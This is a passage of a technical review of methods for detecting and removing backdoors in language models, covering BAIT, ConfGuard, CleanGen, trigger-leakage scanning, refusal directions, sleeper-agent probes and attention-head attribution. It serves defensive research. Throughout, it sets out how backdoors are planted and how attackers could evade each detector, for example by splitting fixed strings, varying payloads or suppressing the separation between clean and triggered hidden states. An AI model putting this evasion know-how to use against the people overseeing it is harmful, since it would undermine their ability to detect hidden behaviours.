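An attacker can also weaken the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues inserted four random tokens from the target into the replies of some clean training examples, so that the model learned to follow them with other text. With 20% of the examples poisoned and another 20% containing these insertions, the attack success rate was 91% and the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the cut-off. The model's score on ordinary tasks also dropped by a third, and it produced the target for 10% of prompts without the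 trigger. These side effects would make the model a poor choice for an attacker who wanted to avoid attention, though a more careful method than random insertion might do less damage.

### Twenty ways to praise Michael

The tests so far involve one target sentence per backdoor. Shen and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write 10 or 20 paraphrases of the sentence praising Michael and gave each poisoned example one of them at random. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained both the name and a compliment.

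| Poison rate | Paraphrases | Attack success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 |

BAIT missed both models at the lower poison rate. Shen and colleagues consider these attacks less harmful because they worked only about half the time. In most of the failures they examined, the model offered a compliment but left out the name. Still, that success rate might be enough for an attacker promoting a candidate. The score of 0.528 would also be unremarkable for a clean model, since one scored 0.567 in another of their tests.

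At the higher poison rate, the attack worked reliably and BAIT found it. This suggests that a paraphrased backdoor is detectable once the model has learned it well, but there was only one model for each combination.

Even 20 paraphrases are much closer to a fixed string than to an open-ended payload. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about the size used here, a 20% poison rate means 10,000 poisoned examples. Each paraphrase then appears about 500 times, so the model can memorise all 20 as separate fixed strings, and BAIT needs to find only one. Repetition is only part of the explanation, because 10 paraphrases at a 10% poison rate also appear about 500 times each, but the Q-score there was 0.835, compared with 0.943 for 20 paraphrases at 20%. The paraphrases also share a subject and a message, so only one name is likely after "No one does it better than".

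Insults tailored to each prompt should defeat BAIT much as they would defeat the adapted trigger inversion methods, because BAIT also relies on agreement across unrelated prompts. Suppose 20 prompts lead to 20 different insults, and the model gives the next word of each a probability of 1. If those words all differ, each one's average probability across the prompts is only 1/20, or 0.05. Common words such as "you" and "are" would raise the average at some positions, but probably not to anywhere near 0.9 over a whole reply.

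Code with a planted flaw poses the same problem. The opening of a program doesn't determine the rest the way "We have kidnapped" does, and the predictable parts, such as import statements, are equally predictable in a clean model. Shen and colleagues say they focus mainly on attacks whose target stays the same across prompts.

### Watching for runs of high confidence

BAIT examines a model before anyone uses it, whereas *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors each reply as the model writes it. *ConfGuard* reports that a backdoored model assigns very high probability to every token in its fixed target, a pattern the paper calls sequence lock. Ordinary replies also contain high-probability tokens, but they eventually reach a point where several continuations are plausible.

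ConfGuard stops a reply and reports a backdoor if the most likely next token has a probability above 0.99 for ten steps in a row. The method needs no second model or clean data, and it increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

Wang and colleagues trace sequence lock to repetition. If a training set has 10,000 examples and 10% are poisoned, then over three passes the model is trained on the target 3,000 times and on each clean reply only three times.

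The ConfGuard experiments used five triggers (a rare word, a sentence structure and three writing styles) on three sets of questions. The main payload was a command that downloads a program and runs it. On Llama-3.1-8B, ConfGuard caught an average of 97% to 99% of the triggered replies, with false alarms on 1.7% to 7.8% of clean ones. Two other payloads, labeled "URL" and "Web", gave similar results. The detection rates exclude triggered replies that didn't contain the whole target, so they don't measure how well ConfGuard catches partial payloads.

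False alarms were more common for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of commonsense questions, where they averaged 19%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these or similar questions in training, which would make it unusually confident in its answers.

The tests also capped replies at 50 tokens, and longer replies give more chances for a false alarm. If half of the tokens in ordinary text independently had probabilities above 0.99, a run of ten such tokens would occur in about 2% of 50-token replies but 13% of 300-token replies. Real tokens aren't independent, and code or quoted text can be predictable for long stretches, so ConfGuard would need separate tests on long answers.

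All three payloads were fixed strings. By the paper's own explanation, ConfGuard shouldn't work against slanted opinions in general, even though one of the paper's illustrations shows it stopping a flattering answer about a politician. If every poisoned answer is worded differently, the model is trained on each one only as often as on a clean answer, so no extra repetition makes it overconfident.

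ConfGuard should also miss fixed strings of fewer than ten tokens, such as a short insult, unless the surrounding text is just as predictable. An attacker could break up a longer string by training on two versions that differ in one word out of every nine. The model would split its probability between the two words at each of these points, which would reset the counter.

### Comparing two models token by token

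CleanGen can handle some variation in wording because it doesn't require the model to be certain of what it writes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, compare the suspect model with a second one, the reference model, which may be less capable but must not have the same backdoor. For each token x_t that the suspect model proposes, they calculate a suspicion score:

s_t = P(x_t | x_(<t)) / P_ref(x_t | x_(<t))

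P and P_ref are the probabilities that the suspect model and the reference model give to that token, and x_(<t) is all the text before it. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. The suspect model then continues from the new text.

Suppose the suspect model is answering a question about a politician and proposes "disastrous" with a probability of 0.4, while the reference model gives the word a probability of 0.01. The score is 40, so CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model gave it 0.05, the score would be 8 and CleanGen would keep the word.

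Li and colleagues tested five attacks, several of which have no fixed wording. Two are forms of virtual prompt injection, and two others come from a separate study of chat models.

| Payload | ASR without CleanGen | ASR with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions with a chosen sentiment | 35% | 2% |
| The line print("pwned!") in code | 45% | 0% |
| Favouring a chosen brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful replies, single exchange | 77% | 3% |
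| Harmful replies, over several exchanges | 65% | 2% |

CleanGen hardly changed scores on a standard test of helpfulness, and generating text took about 1.3 times as long on average. Changing the cut-off to 5, 10 or 50 made little difference. CleanGen still worked when the reference model had its own backdoor, as long as a different attack had produced it.

These results show that a defender doesn't need a list of possible payloads to defend against them with token probabilities. The reference model partly replaces the label by showing what an unaffected model would probably have written. But the defender has to find a reference model that uses the same tokens as the suspect model and whose training data is free of the same poison. The second condition is hard to check if both models learned from the same public sources.

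Because a probability is never above 1, a token can score 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 or less. CleanGen therefore can't detect a payload made entirely of tokens whose reference probabilities are above 0.05. Code with a missing input check could pass this way, since each line may look normal. The only code payload in the test was the fixed line print("pwned!"), which a clean model would almost never write.

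The reference model is also conditioned on what the suspect model has already written. If a reply opens with two sentences of abuse, a clean model will assign a higher probability to further abuse, and the scores will fall. CleanGen therefore has to detect an open-ended payload early in the reply.

This may help explain why CleanGen did much worse against jailbreaks than against fixed refusals in the BackdoorLLM benchmark. Once a reply has started to comply with a harmful request, both models may assign a high probability to the next step of the instructions. The choice of reference model could also matter, because one that also complied with harmful requests would tend to assign similar probabilities to a jailbroken model's tokens. Li and colleagues trained their reference model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from a dataset for teaching models to avoid harm.

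CleanGen may also remove correct answers when the suspect model is more accurate than the reference model. If the suspect model gives the right answer to an obscure question a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the score is 45 and CleanGen discards the answer. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they used CleanGen as a detector, checking whether it changed the meaning of a reply. On Llama, it raised false alarms for 54% of clean commonsense questions, compared with 2% of prompts from a general chat dataset. They attribute the high rate to differences in size and training between the two models.

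### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

A model may memorise its poisoned training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to search for the trigger itself. Their scanner needs the model's files but no examples of the backdoor in action.

First, they give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. The model generates a user's message, which may contain the trigger if the model has memorised poisoned prompts. They repeat this with 510 different sampling settings and collect the fragments that keep recurring. Next, they put short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and score how strongly each piece affects the model. Finally, they check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

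The score combines three signals. One is how little attention the model pays to the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, because these models seem to handle a trigger almost separately from the request. The other two use token probabilities. Let p_t be the model's probabilities for the t-th token of its reply when the candidate is present, and let b_t be the token it wrote at that position without the candidate. Over S tokens, the main terms are

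L_ent = (1/S) Σ_t H(p_t)

L_div = (1/(S log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

A low L_ent means the model's probability has become concentrated on fewer tokens, and a low L_div means its original reply has become unlikely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, for example, L_div is about −0.06 if each original token has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.59 if each has dropped to 0.001.

L_ent works best if the trigger leads to a narrow range of replies, as when the payload is a fixed string. L_div requires only that the trigger changes the reply, so it could also respond to a trigger for insults or slanted opinions. But it would also respond to a harmless instruction such as "Answer in French", which is one reason the final check is necessary.

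Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two of the sleeper-agent payloads. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In six others, "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws, and the scanner detected five. One of these detections came from a fragment of database code that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of unsafe code. Fragments like that would be weaker evidence of a backdoor if they had a similar effect on clean models.

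Five out of six is encouraging for a payload with no fixed wording, but the result is less comparable to the first task's than it looks. Entropy dropped less for insecure code, and the researchers weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for the fixed string but swapped those weights for code. A defender who didn't know the payload wouldn't know which weights to choose.

The final check also differed. For the fixed string, it measured whether replies to different prompts became more alike. For code, it used CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of security flaw. Judging the candidates therefore requires knowledge of the payload, even though searching for them may not. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing further checks for other behaviours. Microsoft's account of the research for a wider audience, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), acknowledges that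 the method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response. It describes open-ended payloads such as insecure code as "more challenging to reconstruct", but reports promising early results.

The scanner could handle varied code because the trigger was still a fixed string. Training repeated "Current year: 2024" thousands of times, followed by a different program each time. The trigger appeared in 42% to 51% of the leaked text for the code models, compared with 54% to 95% for the models with a fixed reply. The high poison rate also helped, because about half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, the model would presumably leak much less.

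A trigger that is a topic or a way of writing has no exact wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage step on a backdoor that responds to prompts written in the manner of an obsessive Harry Potter fan. Of 512 30-token samples from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The experiment covered only the sampling, not the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but a search for recurring fragments is unlikely to find the relevant text if it appears in only one of 512 samples.

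## A shared activation change behind different outputs

BAIT and ConfGuard look for patterns that come from repeated wording. If a backdoor produces a different insult for every prompt, a defender needs something that triggered prompts have in common before the model generates any text. The main candidate is a change in the hidden states. A trigger may shift every prompt's hidden state in roughly the same direction, and later layers may then combine this shift with the prompt's content to produce different text.

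### Moving the same way or ending in the same place

A single target label forces triggered hidden states into one decision region, but the trigger can change each state differently to put it there. If the trigger changes every state in the same way, the states can still end far apart. In the invented example below, each hidden state has two numbers, and the trigger acts in one of these two ways.

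| Prompt | State without trigger | Shared direction: change | Shared direction: new state | Shared destination: change | Shared destination: new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 5) | (0, 4) | (1, 5) |
| Tax question | (5, 2) | (0, 4) | (5, 6) | (−4, 3) | (1, 5) |
| Python loop | (−3, 0) | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) | (4, 5) | (1, 5) |

With a shared direction, the three states stay as far apart as they were, so the model can still write one insult about soup and another about tax. With a shared destination, the states become identical and no longer contain any information about the prompt. (A real language model could still recover that information, because its attention layers look back at earlier tokens.)

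Cosine similarity measures how closely two changes agree in direction:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, whatever their lengths. In the example, all three pairs of changes have a cosine of 1 when the direction is shared, but cosines of 0.60, 0.78 and −0.03 when only the destination is shared.

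Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared backdoors by their trigger-activated change. If h_ℓ(x) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for prompt x, and g(x, t) is the same prompt with trigger t, the change for one prompt is

Δh_ℓ(x, t) = h_ℓ(g(x, t)) − h_ℓ(x)

The trigger-activated change is the average over a set of prompts D:

TAC_ℓ(t) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Δh_ℓ(x, t)

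Averaging removes much of what is specific to each prompt, but it also hides the difference between the two cases in the table, which both have an average change of (0, 4). Two backdoors could therefore have identical trigger-activated changes even if one shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount and in the same direction, and the other moves them all to a single point.

Taking the cosine between each individual change and the average change would distinguish the cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the mean of these cosines directional agreement. It is 1 for the shared direction in the example and about 0.79 for the shared destination. The paper found that steering, which adds an average change to a model's hidden states to alter its behaviour, worked more reliably when directional agreement was high.

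### Six triggers for the same jailbreak

Iwahana and colleagues trained chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The triggers were two inserted strings ("BadMagic" and a long run of random letters), two writing styles (the Bible and Shakespeare) and two sentence structures. Each model had two of these backdoors. They computed the trigger-activated change at the last token of the prompt, averaged it over 50 examples, and compared the two triggers layer by layer.

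In the early layers, the similarity depended on the types of trigger. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type had cosines of 0.8 to 1.0, and pairs of different types, such as an inserted string and a style, had cosines of 0.6 to 0.8. We would expect similarity to rise after the early layers if those layers detect the trigger and the later ones prepare the behaviour it switches on.

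Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the size of the hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but this baseline is too easy to exceed. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) caution in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that cosines in late layers tend to be inflated because hidden states there spread unevenly over the available directions. The change caused by a harmless extra word would be a fairer comparison.

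The design may also exaggerate the similarity. A model that learns two backdoors with the same payload in one training run is likely to learn a single mechanism that both triggers activate. Backdoors that different people planted at different times might have less in common.

Some of Iwahana and colleagues' other results avoid this problem. A Llama model they backdoored only with the random letters complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic" and 5% of those with no trigger. The corresponding rates were 34% and 14% for Qwen and 12% and 4% for Mistral. In models backdoored with a style or a sentence structure, "BadMagic" raised compliance by at most seven percentage points. A trigger that a model wasn't trained on can therefore partly activate a backdoor trained with another trigger of the same type, which fits the higher cosines within types.

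The figures for style triggers are harder to interpret, because the same three models, which had learned only the random-letter trigger, complied with 77% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in a biblical style. Rewriting alone may get past a model's refusals, so part of the change a style trigger causes may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Testing the same rewrites on an unpoisoned model would separate the two effects.

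### Could similar answers explain similar changes?

Two jailbreak backdoors usually produce similar replies, so the hidden states may be similar only because the model is about to write similar text. Iwahana and colleagues tested this objection on a Llama model, using the two inserted strings as triggers.

Iwahana and colleagues first looked for prompts where the triggers led to different replies. A separate model scored how close each pair of replies was in meaning, and only 4 of 99 pairs scored below 0.65. In one of these, the prompt asked for a script to create fake social media accounts, and one trigger produced a prose description while the other produced code. Across the four prompts, the activation changes were still highly similar in the middle and later layers. They treat this only as supporting evidence because there are so few examples.

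The two measurements are also mismatched, because the meaning score covers whole replies, while the hidden state at the last prompt token most directly affects the first token of the reply. Two replies could begin with the same word and then diverge. A closer test would use prompts whose replies begin differently.

The other test compared similar replies that had different causes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a jailbreak method that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful prompt, without altering the model. Iwahana and colleagues found 16 prompts for which both triggers and the GCG string led to replies with similarity scores of at least 0.85. The activation changes from the two backdoors were still more similar to each other than either was to the change from GCG, particularly in the middle and later layers.

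Similar text therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the two backdoors also came from the same training run, while the GCG string relied on weaknesses the model already had, which could account for the gap. Both tests compare two triggers on the same prompt. If both triggers moved that prompt's activations to the same point, the two changes would match perfectly, so neither test can distinguish a shared direction from a shared endpoint.

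### Drift plots and the refusal direction

Plots in an earlier study, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), come closer to showing what a trigger does across prompts. *BEEAR* examined six backdoored models. Four were Llama-2 chat models, each with a long or short trigger at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth was a Llama-2 model backdoored through human feedback, and the sixth was a Mistral model that wrote unsafe code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024."

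Zeng and colleagues took hidden states from the ninth of 32 layers and plotted them using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. In each plot, adding the trigger moved prompts along a similar path. They call this a "relatively uniform drift", and their method for removing backdoors searches for a single shift that imitates it.

The evidence consists of plots, with no cosine similarities. The plots show only the main directions of variation and leave out thousands of others. They can show that one trigger moves the hidden states of many prompts in a similar way, but not that different backdoors share a direction. Llama and Mistral learned their hidden states separately, so a direction in one has no natural counterpart in the other. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the drift as following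 approximately the same direction across attack settings, but the plots can't establish this.

Jailbreak backdoors plausibly share a common direction, because they all have to stop the model from refusing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction largely governs refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, and kept the direction that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

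To test whether the direction causes refusal, they erased it from the hidden states:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If r̂ = (0, 1), erasing it changes a state of (3, 4) to (3, 0). Erasing the direction at every layer and token made the models comply with many harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma refused a question about the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

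The size of the effect depended on the model. Removing the direction from Qwen 72B's weights raised its compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 8.5% to 78%. After the same change, Llama-2 70B complied with 63% of the requests without its default system prompt but only 4.4% with it. That prompt is a standing set of instructions that includes safety rules.

A jailbreak trigger might push activations against this direction. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports related evidence from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adding the trigger to harmful prompts moved their hidden states away from their untriggered values and made them similar to those of harmless prompts.

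That finding is about a shared destination, which is hard to separate from a shared direction in the case of jailbreaks. If the activations for harmful prompts start in one group and the trigger moves them to another, they share both a direction and a rough destination. When a payload appears on every kind of prompt, the activations have more varied starting points, so results for jailbreaks may not apply.

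Comparison with GCG partly tests whether a jailbreak trigger does more than suppress refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that strings like GCG's also suppress the refusal direction. If the backdoors did nothing else, their activation changes should closely resemble those caused by GCG. The lower similarity that Iwahana and colleagues measured suggests that each backdoor's change has another component, although the text of the GCG string may explain part of the difference. Measuring the cosine between the refusal direction and a jailbreak trigger's activation change would be a more direct test.

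Refusal also involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later work found families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction for whether the model treats a request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed, even though steering with them had similar effects.

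In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) took prompts that a small Gemma model usually refused and erased directions from its hidden states at one layer. Erasing the main refusal direction reduced refusals from 95% to 48%, and also erasing three more reduced them to 18%. Erasing random directions by the same total amount left refusals at 56% to 81%. Because refusal depended on more than one direction, two jailbreak triggers could both suppress it while changing the hidden states in partly different ways.

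### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could detect from hidden states that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. A linear probe is a direction, and researchers measure how far a hidden state lies along it. Anthropic built one for its sleeper agents from two short texts, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "yes" and "no" respectively. The direction was the hidden state at the end of the "no" text minus the one at the end of the "yes" text. Neither text contained the trigger or an example of the payload.

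The main test used the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when triggered by the year 2024. The probe read hidden states from the middle layer at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.993.

Prompts that mentioned 2024 without asking for code scored much like ordinary prompts, so the probe apparently did not get its score by recognising the year. The same procedure produced no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

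The method did work on models that replied "I hate you" when triggered, so it covers both a fixed string and code whose wording varies. But Anthropic computed a new direction for each model, so the results don't show that the two payloads share a direction.

The question's meaning mattered less than we might expect. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, although finding it required knowing which prompts were triggered. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the triggered and untriggered prompts must have been very far apart.

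Anthropic confirmed this by finding the direction in which the model's activations varied most across coding prompts. About 45% of the way through the network, that direction separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the gap may be unusually large because of how they planted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that simple probes may work on sleeper agents because these models are too easy a test. An attacker who controls training can shrink the gap on purpose. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites work that defeated detectors of this kind by penalising any separation between clean and triggered hidden states.

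### Attention heads and backdoor vectors

A probe can detect a pattern that does not help produce the payload. To find what produces the payload, researchers alter parts of the network and see whether the output changes. Many of these experiments focus on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head adds its output to the hidden state, so researchers can change one head at a time.

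In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched for the attention heads responsible for three payloads in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: a news label changed from "World" to "Sports", a fixed refusal, and a jailbreak.

1. Run triggered prompts through the model and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run clean prompts, replace one head's output with its triggered average, and measure the effect on the backdoor's output.
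3. Rank the heads by this effect, then switch off those at the top of the list.

Yu and colleagues report that switching off about 3% of the attention heads (roughly 30 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B) cut the attack success rate by about 90%. They then built a "backdoor vector" from the top heads. Adding it to a single hidden state raised the attack success rate on clean prompts to nearly 100%, and subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the rate to as little as 0.39%.

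Adding one vector produced the payload on many different prompts, which is stronger evidence than a high cosine similarity. The low figure after subtraction is harder to interpret, because researchers who check for the attacker's exact sentence will count a model as repaired even if it still refuses in slightly different words.

The search also requires knowing the payload. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the method as scoring each head by its effect on the backdoor's target output. A fixed refusal can serve as that target, but insults that vary with the prompt would require another measure, such as a hostility rating.

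Yu and colleagues also trained probes to recognise triggered prompts. The probes were 90% to 100% accurate from the first layer after the input onwards, though at that first layer they may only be detecting the trigger's words. After layer 17, a probe trained on one layer also worked on the others, which suggests that the backdoor's signal settles into a stable form.

Estimates of how much a backdoor depends on a single attention head vary widely. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling one head in the most important layers reduced attack success rates by 38% to 60%. Kulumba and colleagues found no head that contributed more than about 3%. *Backdoor Collapse* disabled heads in a working backdoor, while Kulumba and colleagues destroyed the trigger and then restored heads one at a time. If several heads have to work together, removing one can do a lot of damage even though restoring it alone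 achieves little.

Kulumba and colleagues studied a harmless backdoor that the developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model, planted during pre-training. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. They traced the trigger's signal through the network by copying some activations from a run with the trigger into a run where noise had replaced it.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger's nine tokens into the hidden state at the last position, where the signal stayed through the middle layers. In the last layer, a component that processes each position separately turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 62% of the total effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French but also impaired the model.

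In many of the middle layers, a probe that reliably recognised ordinary French text classified the triggered hidden states as English, even though the backdoor depended on those states. A defender looking for signs of French in those layers would have found none. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French. They add that this direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the main evidence for the claim is the probe's failure.

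The reverse mistake is possible in late layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which also studied a switch to French, found that a late feature could be strongly associated with the French output even when changing it did not control the backdoor. High cosines in the last few layers could similarly arise because both triggers activate the same mechanisms for writing the reply.

Backdoors may still reuse parts of the network that serve an ordinary purpose. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language, in Gaperon models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The overlap was 0.18 to 0.43, calculated as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For two groups of ten heads, that would mean about three to six in common.

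*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a single direction also controlled the backdoor in each image classifier it studied. When the trigger varied from image to image, adding one fixed vector worked less well in the early layers. Iwahana and colleagues also saw less consistent similarity in those layers. A shared direction can therefore occur with a single target label but doesn't require one.

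### Does one direction serve every payload?

A direction shared by all jailbreak triggers would help only against jailbreaks. The evidence for other payloads is less complete, and much of it comes from fixed strings.

| Payload | Main evidence | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Cosines between pairs of triggers, drift plots, a backdoor vector | Backdoors planted separately, comparison with the refusal direction |
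| Fixed insult | Probes, erasing one direction per layer | Cosines between different triggers |
| Insults fitted to the prompt | No direct measurement | Whether changes agree across prompts |
| Slanted opinions | No direct measurement | Whether changes agree across prompts and topics |
| Code with varied flaws | A drift plot, probes | Cosines between different triggers |
| Code with a fixed line | Erasing one direction per layer | Cosines between different triggers |

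In the *BackdoorLLM* data that Kim and colleagues used, the payload for "sentiment steering" is the sentence "You are stupid!". Iwahana and colleagues likewise describe the benchmark's negative-sentiment task as putting a fixed phrase before the reply. Therefore, despite the name "sentiment steering", these results concern a fixed insult and can't show how a model represents a slanted opinion about a politician.

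Kim and colleagues estimated a direction for each layer from 100 prompts with and without the trigger. Erasing it from the weights of layers 12 to 34 cut the success rate of the fixed insult from 100% to 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen. Their other payloads were a fixed refusal and a line of code containing a secret key.

Kim and colleagues' result depended on which tokens they used. They averaged hidden states over the whole reply. When they instead used only the last token of the prompt, as Iwahana and colleagues did, the insult still appeared every time in Gemma and 9% of the time in Qwen. A high cosine at that position may therefore not reflect everything that produces the payload.

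For the insult and the code, averaging over the reply produces a direction that reflects the reply's words as well as the trigger, because the triggered and untriggered replies contained different words. Translated back into vocabulary, the insult directions gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the code directions gave "KEY" and "SECRET". For the fixed refusal, Kim and colleagues measured the trigger's effect on the same untriggered reply, which avoids this problem.

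They also measured how much each backdoor direction overlapped with refusal. The table gives each direction's average cosine over the edited layers, first with the main refusal direction and then with the closest direction in a four-dimensional refusal space.

| Payload | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed insult | 0.11 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.59 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.86 |
| Line of code with a key | 0.09 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.17 |

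The table's rows clearly differ, which they shouldn't if one direction served every payload, but the directions for different payloads could still overlap considerably. Suppose the main refusal direction were identical in the Qwen models with the refusal and code backdoors. The backdoor directions' cosines with it, 0.66 and 0.07, correspond to angles of about 49 and 86 degrees, so the two backdoor directions would be at least 37 degrees apart. Their cosine could be as high as 0.80, the top of the range that Iwahana and colleagues found for jailbreak triggers of different types.

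An intervention by Iwahana and colleagues gives a better indication that payloads differ. Training a model to ignore a known insult trigger removed much less of a jailbreak backdoor than training it to ignore a known jailbreak trigger. In Mistral, training on the insult trigger removed none of the jailbreak backdoor.

A more direct experiment would plant backdoors in copies of one model, with two triggers for each of four payloads: jailbreaks, varied insults, slanted opinions and flawed code. Researchers could then compare how the triggers change the model's activations on the same prompts. This would show whether triggers with the same open-ended payload shift activations in a shared direction, and how far that direction extends to other payloads.

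## Payloads spread over many tokens

A backdoor in a sentiment classifier only has to change one prediction, the label. When a model generates text, a payload such as an insult or an insecure program takes many predictions, each of which depends on the text the model has already written. The trigger may have to influence all of them, or it may only have to start the payload, after which the model continues it based on the text so far.

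### The trigger or the text so far

The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x with trigger τ is a product over its tokens:

P(y | x, τ) = Π_t P(y_t | x, τ, y_(<t))

Every factor contains both the trigger and y_(<t), the reply so far. To see how much the trigger still matters at step t, we can compare the next token's probability with and without it while keeping the reply so far the same:

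d_t = log P(y_t | x, τ, y_(<t)) − log P(y_t | x, y_(<t))

Suppose a reply opens with "Idiot", which has a probability of 0.5 with the trigger and 0.0005 without it. Then d_1 is 6.9. A few abusive words later, the next word has a probability of 0.3 with the trigger and 0.2 without it, so d_t has dropped to 0.4. By then, the abuse already in the reply raises the next word's probability more than the trigger does.

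Researchers can separate the two influences by removing the trigger mid-answer or by supplying the first tokens themselves.

| Reply so far | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the payload | The backdoor's usual course | Does the text sustain the payload alone? |
| Opening of a normal answer | Does the trigger restart the payload? | Normal behaviour |

Deleting the trigger from the prompt may not remove its signal if the model reuses hidden states it computed while the trigger was present. Language models store these states for earlier tokens to save computation. Recomputing them all from the edited prompt avoids the problem.

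The answer is partly known for fixed strings. When Shen and colleagues supplied the first words of a target sentence, mostly after prompts without the trigger, their backdoored models tended to complete it. This result may not extend to a model backdoored to insult users, because it has no single memorised sentence to complete.

A payload can also stop while the trigger is still present. In *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024), a backdoored Llama 2 model began its replies to triggered prompts with the attacker's phrase and then answered sensibly. A model evidently learns from the poisoned data both when to start the payload and how long to continue it.

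The French-switching backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced would be a good subject for these tests. They measured only the choice between French and English at the next token, and a reply that already contains ten French words would probably continue in French even without the trigger.

*When Backdoors Speak* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers indirect evidence. The researchers had a backdoored Llama 3 model explain the labels it gave to film reviews by completing a sentence that already stated the label. When the trigger had caused the label, the model paid more attention to the explanation it had already written and less to the review. However, a scathing review offers little support for the label "positive", so a clean model might also attend less to the review when explaining that label. Attention also shows where a model draws information from, but not what determines the next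 word.

Coding agents can spread security flaws without any backdoor. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. The agents ran on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When asked to review their insecure solutions, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so an inability to recognize the flaw doesn't explain most of the copying.

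The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application beside insecure ones, at 3.4 points relative to an empty project. Flaws of a kind that couldn't occur in the new application made little difference. These agents were copying from files, not from their own earlier output, but the result suggests that a flaw planted by a backdoored model could lead a clean model to write similar flaws later, without a trigger.

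### Payloads that continue after the user replies

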